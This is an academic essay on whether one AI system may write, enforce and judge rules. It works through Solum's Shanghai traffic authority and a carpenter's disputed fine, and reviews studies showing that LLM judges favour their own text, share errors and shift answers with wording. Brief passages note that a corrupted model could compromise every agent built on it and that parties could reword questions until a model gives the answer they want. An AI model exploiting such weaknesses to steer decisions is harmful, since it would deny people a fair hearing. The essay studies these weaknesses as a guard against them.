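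Another of his arguments, about perfect enforcement, concerns the decision whether to bring a case. Legislators often set harsh penalties because they expect officials to pursue only serious offenders. If AI detects every breach and the president orders officials to act on all of them, the law becomes harsher without a change in its wording. The UAE's plan for immediate enforcement raises the same problem, because a trader whose seal expired yesterday would lose the chance of a warning.

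His remedy is to keep places in government "where the executive doesn't speak with one mind", mainly because disagreement and delay inside the bureaucracy protect people from tyranny. He would therefore have less to fear from a president everyone could trust. But agencies that judge cases have a reason to keep such places whatever the president's character. Suppose the FTC's in-house judge must run her draft decision on the kitchen scales through the president's model before issuing it. The company has argued its case to her, but the model changes her draft to fit a preference formed before the company said anything. This would be a form of telephone justice, applied automatically to every case.

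## What is lost when one trustworthy AI system writes, enforces and judges the rules

None of these governments has given one system final authority to make rules, enforce them and judge people under them. In *Artificially Intelligent Law*, Solum (2019) imagines a city that comes close to doing so, and where the arrangement works.

### The Shanghai traffic authority

In Solum's story, a future Shanghai has an intersection where ten major roads, three highways, six light rail lines and twenty-three walkways meet. Drivers find a way around every rule that human officials make. Each driver would benefit if everyone obeyed, but nobody trusts the others to, so almost everyone cheats and a five-hour commute can take five days.

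The city hands the problem to the Shanghai Artificially Intelligent Traffic Authority, which works like this:

1. It writes the traffic code and explains it to drivers through signs, billboards and online videos.
2. It watches the roads electronically, and its cranes lift offenders' vehicles out of the traffic.
3. It decides cases automatically, with fines for minor offences and jail for serious ones.
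4. It makes random changes to the rules and signs, measures what happens to the traffic, and revises the code accordingly.

The penalties change too. The fine for running an ordinary stop sign is 2,000 yuan, rising to 5,000 if the sign is flashing and 10,000 if it is also spinning and changing colour. When the authority detects a new kind of driving that slows everyone down, it can invent a word for the behaviour, make it an offence, and run a campaign to publicise the word. The first few days go badly, but within two years traffic flows smoothly, people are happier, and some want the authority to regulate other things.

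This is close to the third degree of unified AI administration, since Solum mentions no court or official who could set aside the authority's fines.

### Solum's comparison with agencies

Solum says that he is not arguing for such a system. He wants to find out which objections to it would stand up, and his reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. We should judge a legal system by what it is able to do, whether people or machines run it.
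2. The right comparison is with the human institutions that do similar work, such as regulatory agencies.
3. An AI system might do as well as those agencies at answering to democratic institutions, being transparent, and keeping to the task that the legislature set.
4. If it did, the objection that it lacked legitimacy would be misplaced, or would count equally against the agencies.

He supports the third premise by going through these requirements in turn. A legislature can authorise an AI system by statute, just as it authorises an agency. In the United States, Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it could give one to a machine. Solum insists that the rules be published, because a rule that existed only inside the system would be a secret law. He is less strict about disclosing how the system arrives at its rules, because outsiders cannot see the backroom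 deals that shape human legislation either.

He treats equity, meaning fair exceptions for unusual cases, as a question of justice rather than legitimacy, but his answer is similar. The objection would disappear if the system could make exceptions as well as human regulators do, and they may not do it very well.

The comparison with agencies is fair, but Solum leaves out the main reason their combined powers are acceptable, which is that a court outside the agency can set its decisions aside. He does require that officials should act only within their constitutional roles, which sounds like the separation of powers, but he applies this only to whether a legislature may hand over its lawmaking. The traffic authority could meet every requirement he lists and still hear appeals against its own fines under its own rules, as the market official did.

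Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, gives a reason to doubt the first premise. Avery calls transparency, accuracy and accountability the "easy" problems of AI-made law, because we can at least imagine solving them. The hard problem is whether law that a machine wrote or substantially shaped could ever have the legitimacy of law that people made. If legitimacy depends partly on who makes the law, good performance alone cannot make a law legitimate. But this objection would apply equally to three separate AI systems, so it does not show what is wrong with giving all three functions to one system.

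### One driver's case

Suppose the authority is accurate and benevolent, and people have good reason to believe it is. It discovers that large gaps between vehicles slow the intersection. It invents a word for leaving such gaps and adds a rule that no driver may leave more than two vehicle lengths of empty road ahead.

A carpenter drives through in a van towing a heavy trailer. The van is five metres long, or ten with the trailer. She leaves a gap of fifteen metres because the load makes her slow to stop. If "vehicle" means only the van, her limit is ten metres and she has broken the rule. If it includes the trailer, her limit is twenty and she has not. The authority decides that it means only the van and fines her 2,000 yuan.

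The table follows her through the main parts of the process that Waldron thinks should come between a policy and a penalty.

| What the carpenter should have | Under Solum's authority | Could a better design supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A published rule, and notice of it | Yes, on signs and in videos | It already does |
| A definite accusation | Yes, with a record of the gap | It already does |
| Reasons for the decision | Possibly, if the designers provide for them | Yes |
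| Time to plan around the rule | No, because the rules and fines keep changing | Yes |
| A general debate before anyone applies the rule | No | Partly |
| A hearing before the penalty | No | Yes |
| An interpreter who did not write the rule | No | No, but the authority could learn to read its rules as a stranger would |
| Somebody else to appeal to | No | Not while it keeps the last word |

The first two rows are real achievements. Many human legislatures publish their rules in language that few people read, and Solum's authority advertises.

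Solum suggests that the system might explain itself, and that even an approximate account of how it reached a rule could be as informative as what people learn about human lawmaking. But an approximate account is less useful to someone contesting a fine. If the authority tells the carpenter that trailers do not count, but something else decided her case, she can refute the explanation and still have to pay.

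Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that this problem cannot be fixed, because a valid judgment has to rest on the right kind of rationale. Even an AI system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be relying on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. One way to test a particular system is to refute its stated reason and see whether the decision changes. If it reliably does, the carpenter has most of what she wanted from being given reasons, though Ebrahimi Afrouzi could still deny that she has had a valid judgment. Like Avery's, this objection would apply equally to an AI system that only judged.

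### Rules that never settle

The carpenter has to decide whether to replace her trailer with a shorter one. That depends on how long the gap rule will last and the penalty for breaking it, and the authority may change both the rule and the penalty next week. She can find out the rule on any given morning, but she cannot plan a business around it. The random experiments make this worse, because the authority may temporarily change the rule on her route just to see what happens.

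A rule's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. De Gregorio (2023) points out in *The Normative Power of Artificial Intelligence* that learning systems revise their own standards through experience, for instance about which posts count as harmful hate speech or which citizens count as potential suspects. After a month of bad jams, the traffic authority might start reading "vehicle" more narrowly, and drivers could not see that change the way they could see a new sign.

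The authority could announce changes to the code three months ahead, bring them in twice a year, and keep its reading of the code fixed in between. This would slow it down, and the city wanted a system that could adapt as fast as drivers found ways around it. But much of that adapting does not change what people can be punished for. Some motorways already vary their speed limits by the hour, which wrongs nobody because drivers can see the number and slow down. The authority could move lanes and retime signals every minute but leave offences and penalties alone for six months. It would be somewhat less efficient, but the carpenter would have time to plan.

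A bolder reply is that people would not need settled rules if they could always ask. Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie's *The Legal Singularity* (2023) points in this direction. The legal scholar Markou (2026), who criticises the book, describes it as a programme for reorganising law around computational specification and real-time prediction. If the carpenter could ask the authority at any moment whether fifteen metres was too much, and rely on the answer, she would never be caught out on the road. But she would not know whether fifteen metres would still be allowed next year, when she will still be paying for the new trailer.

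The most radical reply is that an advanced system might not need rules at all. The abstract of a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), traces the value of law to human limitations. People can remember and process only so much, are prone to bias and favouritism, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. An authority like Solum's could perhaps stop writing a traffic code and tell each driver when to go.

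That might well be the best way to run an intersection, and police officers already do something similar with hand signals. But while the ruler would be free of the human limitations, the drivers would not, and they would still need to know in advance what could send them to jail. And if the carpenter thought the authority had treated her unfairly, she would have no rule against which to check its individual instruction to her.

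### The missing debate

The legislature decided only that traffic should flow. The authority notices how particular people drive, then writes and adopts a rule against it. Nobody debates the gap rule before the first driver is penalized for breaking it.

Waldron thinks people have trouble thinking generally while they handle individual cases. A sufficiently competent system would not have this trouble, but it could still single out particular people, as a legislature does when it passes a bill of attainder. Suppose one stubborn driver causes a jam every Tuesday. The most efficient rule might fit only him, and the system could find that rule without ill will and while predicting its effects perfectly. A designer could forbid rules that in practice apply to only a few identifiable people, though defining such rules would take some skill.

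The authority could also publish its drafts and invite comments. The carpenter could point out that loaded trailers need more room to stop, and the authority could answer her and everyone else who wrote in, which no council has time to do. This would restore much of what she lost, since she would have had her say before the rule applied to anyone, but she would still have no share in the decision.

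Solum would say that she already has a share, because she elects the legislature that gave the authority its job. That is probably enough for lane markings, but it is less convincing for the jail terms. The authority sets its punishments by modelling their harms and benefits, so it has to decide how many hours of other people's commuting are worth a month of someone's freedom. Two people can agree on every prediction about traffic and still disagree about that, so a system that predicts accurately could still get it wrong.

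Solum chose traffic because he thought readers would find it uncontroversial. He also imagines AI systems that regulate greenhouse gas emissions, write the rules for prisons, and detain people who are planning terrorist attacks. He expects these to be politically contentious because each creates winners and losers. A legislature could keep the hardest questions for itself by capping the fines, ruling out jail, or voting on every new offence. Each measure would restore some of the debate by taking some lawmaking away from the system.

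### The author as interpreter

The market official dismissed the trader's appeal because she remembered what she had meant. The traffic authority may have no such intention to remember. Solum first published the intersection story in a 2014 article about legal meaning. According to a review in Jotwell, he used the story to show that what a legal text communicates does not depend on the mental states of individual legislators. Drivers learn what a spinning stop sign means even though no person ever meant anything by it. If that is right, the authority has no private intention that could override its words, so it has to go by what "vehicle" means to drivers, as the carpenter does.

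The authority does, however, have the objective of reducing waiting times. If it let this objective settle every doubtful word, "vehicle" would always mean whatever kept traffic moving. Human courts also consider a law's purpose, but they weigh it against other things. In Waldron's account, the parties at a hearing argue about how to understand the rule and how it relates to the rest of the law. Suppose another part of the traffic code, on braking distances, treats a van and its trailer as one vehicle. The carpenter then has a strong argument, and the authority ought to accept it even if traffic slows as a result.

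The system could be designed to decide each case by the published code, ignore the decision's effect on waiting times unless the code said otherwise, and change the wording only for future drivers. This is separation in thought, and a machine might be better at it than Hobbes's sovereign was, provided engineers could check that its drafting aims were not influencing its judgments. Whether they should build the judging part as a separate system is a further question. If the system is reliable, as assumed here, this design would give the carpenter nearly everything she could want from an interpreter who had not written the rule.

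### Nobody else to appeal to

The remaining difficulty is with cases the code does not settle. Suppose it does not specify whether a trailer is part of a vehicle, and sensible people read it both ways. Assuming that the authority is accurate does not help, because there is no correct answer to find. Somebody has to choose a reading, and the authority that chooses also wrote the rule and accused the carpenter of breaking it.

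An outside judge would choose no more accurately, but unlike the authority, she would not be a party to the dispute. Someone could answer that a benevolent system is a party only in name, because it has no interest in the 2,000 yuan. The authority could also adopt a rule that drivers always win doubtful cases, as criminal courts in some countries resolve real ambiguities in a statute in favour of the accused. This would help the carpenter a good deal, but the authority would still decide which cases were doubtful, and the two sides often disagree about that. The carpenter may think the word is obviously unclear while the authority thinks it is clear.

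Better hearings would not fully solve this either, though they are worth having. The authority could move a vehicle that was blocking the road and hold a hearing before fining anyone. Even a very accurate system would learn something from the hearing, since its cameras recorded the fifteen metres but not the weight of the timber in the trailer. It could consider the carpenter's arguments patiently and change its mind. But she would have made all her arguments to the authority that accused her, and if it still disagreed, she would have nobody else to ask.

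Improving the system cannot repair this loss, because the loss follows directly from the fact that one system has the final say. A city could repair it by letting a court overrule the authority, but the city would then no longer have unified AI administration in the third degree.

The loss is easy to exaggerate. Solum notes that when a camera issues a traffic ticket today, most people pay because contesting it costs more than they could win. For them the machine's decision is already nearly final, and few feel degraded by it. The carpenter loses something under the improved design only if she has a right to have someone else hold the authority to its own rules. If she does, the loss matters more as penalties get heavier. If the same authority jailed a driver based on its own reading of an ambiguous word, she would have a serious complaint, even if the reading was reasonable and her hearing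 was long and courteous.

### Judges who can be judged

The carpenter might put her complaint more simply and say that the authority has never had to drive a van. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, turn this kind of thought into an argument. People often defend human judges on the ground that they catch disastrous mistakes that a machine would miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect that defence to wear thin as machines improve, so they look for one that would hold even against a machine that judged better than any person:

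1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves.
2. When they are, they know that they could have been in the defendant's place, and their judgment is a form of self-rule.
3. An AI system cannot be in the defendant's place.
4. Therefore an AI system should not judge people, however accurate it is.

Their main example is the criminal jury, because a juror this year could be a defendant next year. They admit that this was not, in any strong sense, the historical reason for having juries, but they think it explains some of the jury's core features. They say robots will be ready to judge when the law has robot defendants.

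Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that being able to swap roles is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. For example, if the point is to make judges careful and humane, we have already assumed that the AI authority is both. We may therefore need role-reversibility only from human judges.

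This reply succeeds if the value of role-reversibility is instrumental. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make a stronger claim, that citizens owe it to one another as equals whatever results it produces. But their position is harder to defend after *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez 2023), where they argue that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. This makes role-reversibility a means to mercy, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi says a machine might supply that kind of value differently.

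The claim about automation is also less clear than it looks. The authority could cancel the carpenter's fine even though she deserved it, saving her 2,000 yuan, but it could not do so as someone who might one day need mercy too. Some defendants would care about that, and others would be content to keep the money.

Human judges often meet the ideal of role-reversibility only formally. A wealthy judge who sentences someone for sleeping in a doorway is subject to the same law, but nobody expects her to be charged under it. The first premise therefore needs a standard for how realistic the possibility of changing places must be. A bare legal possibility does little to guarantee fellow feeling, but if the possibility has to be realistic, much human judging also fails the standard.

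As an objection to AI systems, the argument is about their being machines, not about one system holding all three functions. If three unconnected systems wrote the traffic code, enforced it and heard the appeals, the one that heard the appeals would be no more able to stand trial than the single authority was. The argument also gives no reason to object to one system writing and enforcing the code while people decide the cases, unless it applies to lawmaking too. It might, because Locke wanted legislators to live under the laws they made, and the authority never has to live under its own traffic laws.

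But the argument does count against combining the functions when the ruler is human. The market official lives in the town and could easily break the seal rule herself. If she hears every appeal, though, nobody else can judge her, so she and the trader can never change places. The town would need only a second judge, because the official and that judge are both people. In Shanghai, the second judge would also have to be someone who could end up as a defendant. A jury of other drivers would qualify, and if it could overrule the authority about the trailer, the carpenter would also have somebody else to appeal to.

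## Whether separate AI components can replace separate institutions

A city could keep its AI traffic authority and try to answer the carpenter's complaint without a jury by splitting the authority into three components: one to write the traffic code, one to watch the roads and bring charges, and one to hear appeals. The carpenter would then have somebody else to appeal to, provided that the appeals component counts as a separate party from the other two.

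### What makes two AI components separate

Each human official is a separate person with their own memory, judgment and job. When a town has a colleague hear appeals against the market official's decisions, this separation gives a trader who appeals three advantages at once. The judge did not write the rule, may read it differently, and can refuse to take orders from the official.

AI components can have one of these advantages without the others. If the market official could make a copy of herself each morning with no memory of the previous day, the copy who heard the trader's appeal would not remember what the official had meant by "every scale on a stall". But the copy would probably read the words as the official did, and if both took orders from the same mayor, he could tell both what to decide.

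The city has at least four designs to choose from, and they meet the three ideals to different degrees.

| Design | Separate functions | Separate persons | Mutual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model given three roles | Yes, if it keeps the roles distinct | No | No |
| Three copies of one model with separate records | Yes | In memory only | Weak, because copies tend to make the same mistakes |
| Three models from different developers | Yes | In memory, and partly in judgment | Yes, if each can block the others and no single office can override them |
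| AI tools serving separate human institutions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the officials really decide |

One model with three roles relies entirely on separation in thought. If the city uses three copies, it can give the judging copy the published code, the charge and the carpenter's reply, but nothing about how the rule came to be written. This is stricter than separating employees within an agency, because an agency cannot erase what an employee remembers. Models from different developers might also read the code differently. In the last design, a council, a police force and a court each use AI tools but make their own decisions. If they all rely on the same model, the arrangement becomes the second degree of unified AI administration.

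### Do models favour their own work?

When the carpenter appeals, the judging component has to compare the enforcement component's statement of the case with her reply. If both components run on one model, that model wrote one of the two texts it is comparing.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether language models are biased towards their own writing. The researchers showed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 pairs of news article summaries, one of which the model had written, and asked which was better and, separately, which was the model's own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. All three models tended to rate their own summaries as better, most strongly when a person had written the other one. After extra training, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time and also favoured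 them more. This suggests that recognition causes the favouritism, although the researchers acknowledge that a correlation cannot prove it.

A model might also choose its own answer because the answer is better, or because the question is too hard for it to judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies with a control for this, using 16 models. On questions where the judging model had given the worse answer, they compared its votes for that answer with its votes for equally poor answers by other models. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, so much of the apparent favouritism was poor judging. Some of the favouritism was real, though. On one set of general requests, a Gemma model gave its own worse answers an average 43.5% chance of winning, about 23 percentage points more than it gave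 equally poor answers by other models.

Using a different model from the same developer would not fully solve the problem. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of models judge one another's answers 9,312 times, with no model judging its own. Each family's answers still did 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points better with a judge from the same family than with the other judges. The order of the answers mattered more, and swapping it changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. If an appeal could depend on whether the judge read the carpenter's reply first or second, she would not get a proper hearing, even from a judge that favoured nobody.

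A model from another developer would not be judging its own family's work, but it may share a bias towards model-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. The models shared a preference for model-written text, and on products they chose it far more often than people did. Their extra preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses a business interest in the question.

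That experiment did not test appeals against fines. If the same preference affected them, the carpenter would be at a disadvantage whichever developer's model decided her appeal, because a model would have written the city's case and she would have written her own. She could get a model to write her reply, but then she would be paying for a writing style that should not affect the decision.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

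A second AI judge can correct the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would have produced a match only a third of the time. Models from the same company matched more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, so a government that buys better models may be less able to rely on one to catch another's remaining mistakes.

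Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, almost every applicant would have got at least one. Some of those left out were presumably unsuited to the job, but the result suggests that a second model may not assess a case independently of the first.

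Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they always erred together. A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation, *r*, and the number of judges, *k*, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

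*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For the nine models this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Taking only the best model from each family did not help, since those seven were worth 1.9 independent judges. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the set of sentences.

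The carpenter needs to know how often the judge would catch the enforcer's mistakes, since the traffic components would not vote as a panel. Suppose each component decides one case in ten wrongly. If their mistakes were unrelated, the judge would correct nine of every ten wrong decisions. With a correlation of 0.391, it would correct between five and six. The real figure for traffic appeals could be quite different, since classifying sentences is much simpler than hearing a case.

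### Do models read rules consistently?

A judge's reading of a rule should not depend on how someone words the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models for this consistency, using 138 insurance disputes. In one example, adapted from a real case, a contractor insured for "landscaping" has installed an in-ground trampoline. The researchers asked about each dispute in nine ways, such as, in this example, whether the contractor was covered, whether he was not covered, and whether the model agreed that he was covered.

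Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same answer to all nine versions of the question. This measure is strict, because one differing answer counts as inconsistency, and one version contained a double negative that people also find hard. But even without the four versions that most often produced answers that differed from the rest, the models were fully consistent only 33% of the time. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes. Newer systems may do better, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and most of the other models were small or had little training beyond the basic stages.

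This kind of instability affects how the city should connect its components. If the enforcement component writes the question that the judging component answers, its wording could decide the appeal without anyone giving the judge an order. Purushothama and colleagues warn that people with an interest in a case could try different wordings until they get the answer they want.

A perfectly consistent model could create a different problem. In the trampoline case, the American federal judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to explore what "landscaping" ordinarily means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that this use assumes there is one correct answer. The assumption fails in the carpenter's case if sensible people disagree about whether "vehicle" includes a trailer. If every court asked the same model and it always excluded the trailer, that reading could become settled law without any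 legislature choosing it or any judge having to defend it.

### What the experiments cannot show

This evidence bears on safety, because a judge that repeats the enforcer's mistakes gives people little protection against those mistakes. It also bears on the integrity of judging, because an appeal should depend on the rule and the arguments. Researchers can test this by changing who wrote a text, the order of the texts or the wording of the question, and seeing whether the decision changes when it should not.

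But no such experiment can show whether the city owes the carpenter a judge other than the authority that accused her. Two human judges who trained at the same law school may make many of the same mistakes, yet a defendant who loses before both has still had an appeal. Using three models with unrelated errors would not guarantee the carpenter an appeal, because the city could still let the engineer who approved the charge overrule them all. She might get very accurate decisions, but nobody would have the authority to overrule the engineer. Whether that wrongs her depends on what dignity requires.

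### Proposals for AI branches of government

A few designers have proposed dividing legislative, executive and judicial roles among AI agents, software and people. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, describe a system for AI agents that belong to different owners and do business with one another online. It divides the work like this:

- Agents propose, debate and vote on rules, which take the form of smart contracts, programs that run on a shared public ledger.
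- Software carries out tasks within those contracts.
- Humans adjudicate, and penalties fall on the person responsible for each agent.

In theory, this meets all three ideals and keeps people as judges. However, Ruan and Zhang treat the contracts as the law itself, so Hildebrandt's worry about self-executing code applies. The software can freeze an agent's work before any human has considered the case. They also acknowledge that a corrupted model could compromise every agent that runs on it at once, and recommend using several providers. That would help against sabotage of one model, but Kohli's results suggest it would help less against mistakes that models share.

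Ruan and Zhang designed an experiment with 200 agents over 200 rounds to compare versions of the system ranging from no rules to all three branches. They stated in advance which results would count against their hypotheses. But they had not yet named the main model, planned only to simulate the human judges, and left fuller tests against attackers to a later paper. This design alone gives no evidence that the branches would work.

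*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) applies the same three-branch idea to a related system called NetX and leaves the formal theory to a companion paper. It places trust in the code that binds the agents rather than in any agent's reasoning. This makes sense for traders who know nothing about each other's agents, but it would not help the carpenter, whose dispute is about what a word in the rule means.

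In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They propose a different kind of separation, with checks and balances among these four actors. Their proposal is conceptual and concerns how much power AI systems should have relative to the other three, so a city could follow it and still let one AI system both write the traffic code and hear the appeals.

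### Who controls the components

Waldron's third premise was that the stages keep their integrity only if different institutions carry them out. This is a reasonable generalisation about people, because an official cannot forget on request what she meant by a rule. An AI system might be an exception. Engineers could keep all knowledge of the drafting from the copy that judges, and test that copy by running the same appeal a hundred times with the arguments in different orders. A model that passed enough tests of this kind might keep the stages apart better than three human officials who socialise with each other. These experiments did not show any of the models to be that reliable, but the premise could be false of a future model.

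Separate institutions would still add something, because some of what they contribute does not depend on skill. An elected council gives drivers a share in making the rules, and it can reject a draft. A court can tell the city it is wrong, or choose the carpenter's reading when the code supports two. Both can demand explanations from the police. They can do these things because they have their own authority, which a component does not get just by running on a separate computer.

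Somebody has to choose the models, write their instructions, decide which records each one receives, and replace any that fail. If one office does all of this, it can rewrite the judging component's instructions after a decision it dislikes, or swap it for a model that never counts trailers. The city would have divided the work but left the power in one office, much as Chinese doctrine recommends. Buying the components from three developers would not change this, since that office would still decide which ones to keep.

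The city could imitate judicial tenure by passing a law that locked the judging component's model and instructions for ten years. The enforcers could then neither replace it nor tell it what to decide. If having somebody else to appeal to requires only independent authority, the carpenter would have it. But if the component turned out to misread every case about trailers, someone would need the power to unlock and repair it. If the enforcers held that power, they could control the component again, and if nobody held it, drivers would be stuck with the mistake until the lock expired. The obvious choice is a body independent of the enforcers, such as a court, which is the kind of institution the components were meant to replace.

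A court that uses AI as a tool avoids this difficulty but needs some control over the tool. Schneier and Sanders would rather a legislator draft bills with a trustworthy tool under his exclusive control than with corporate lobbyists, and the same reasoning applies to judges. They also note that a judge may have no duty to disclose that she consulted an AI system. The carpenter could hardly dispute a reading of "vehicle" without knowing where it came from.

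The court should also check whether its tool makes the same mistakes as the one the police use, since tools from different developers can still share errors. If the errors match closely, the judge would be wise to read the carpenter's arguments and write down a provisional view before looking at the tool's answer.
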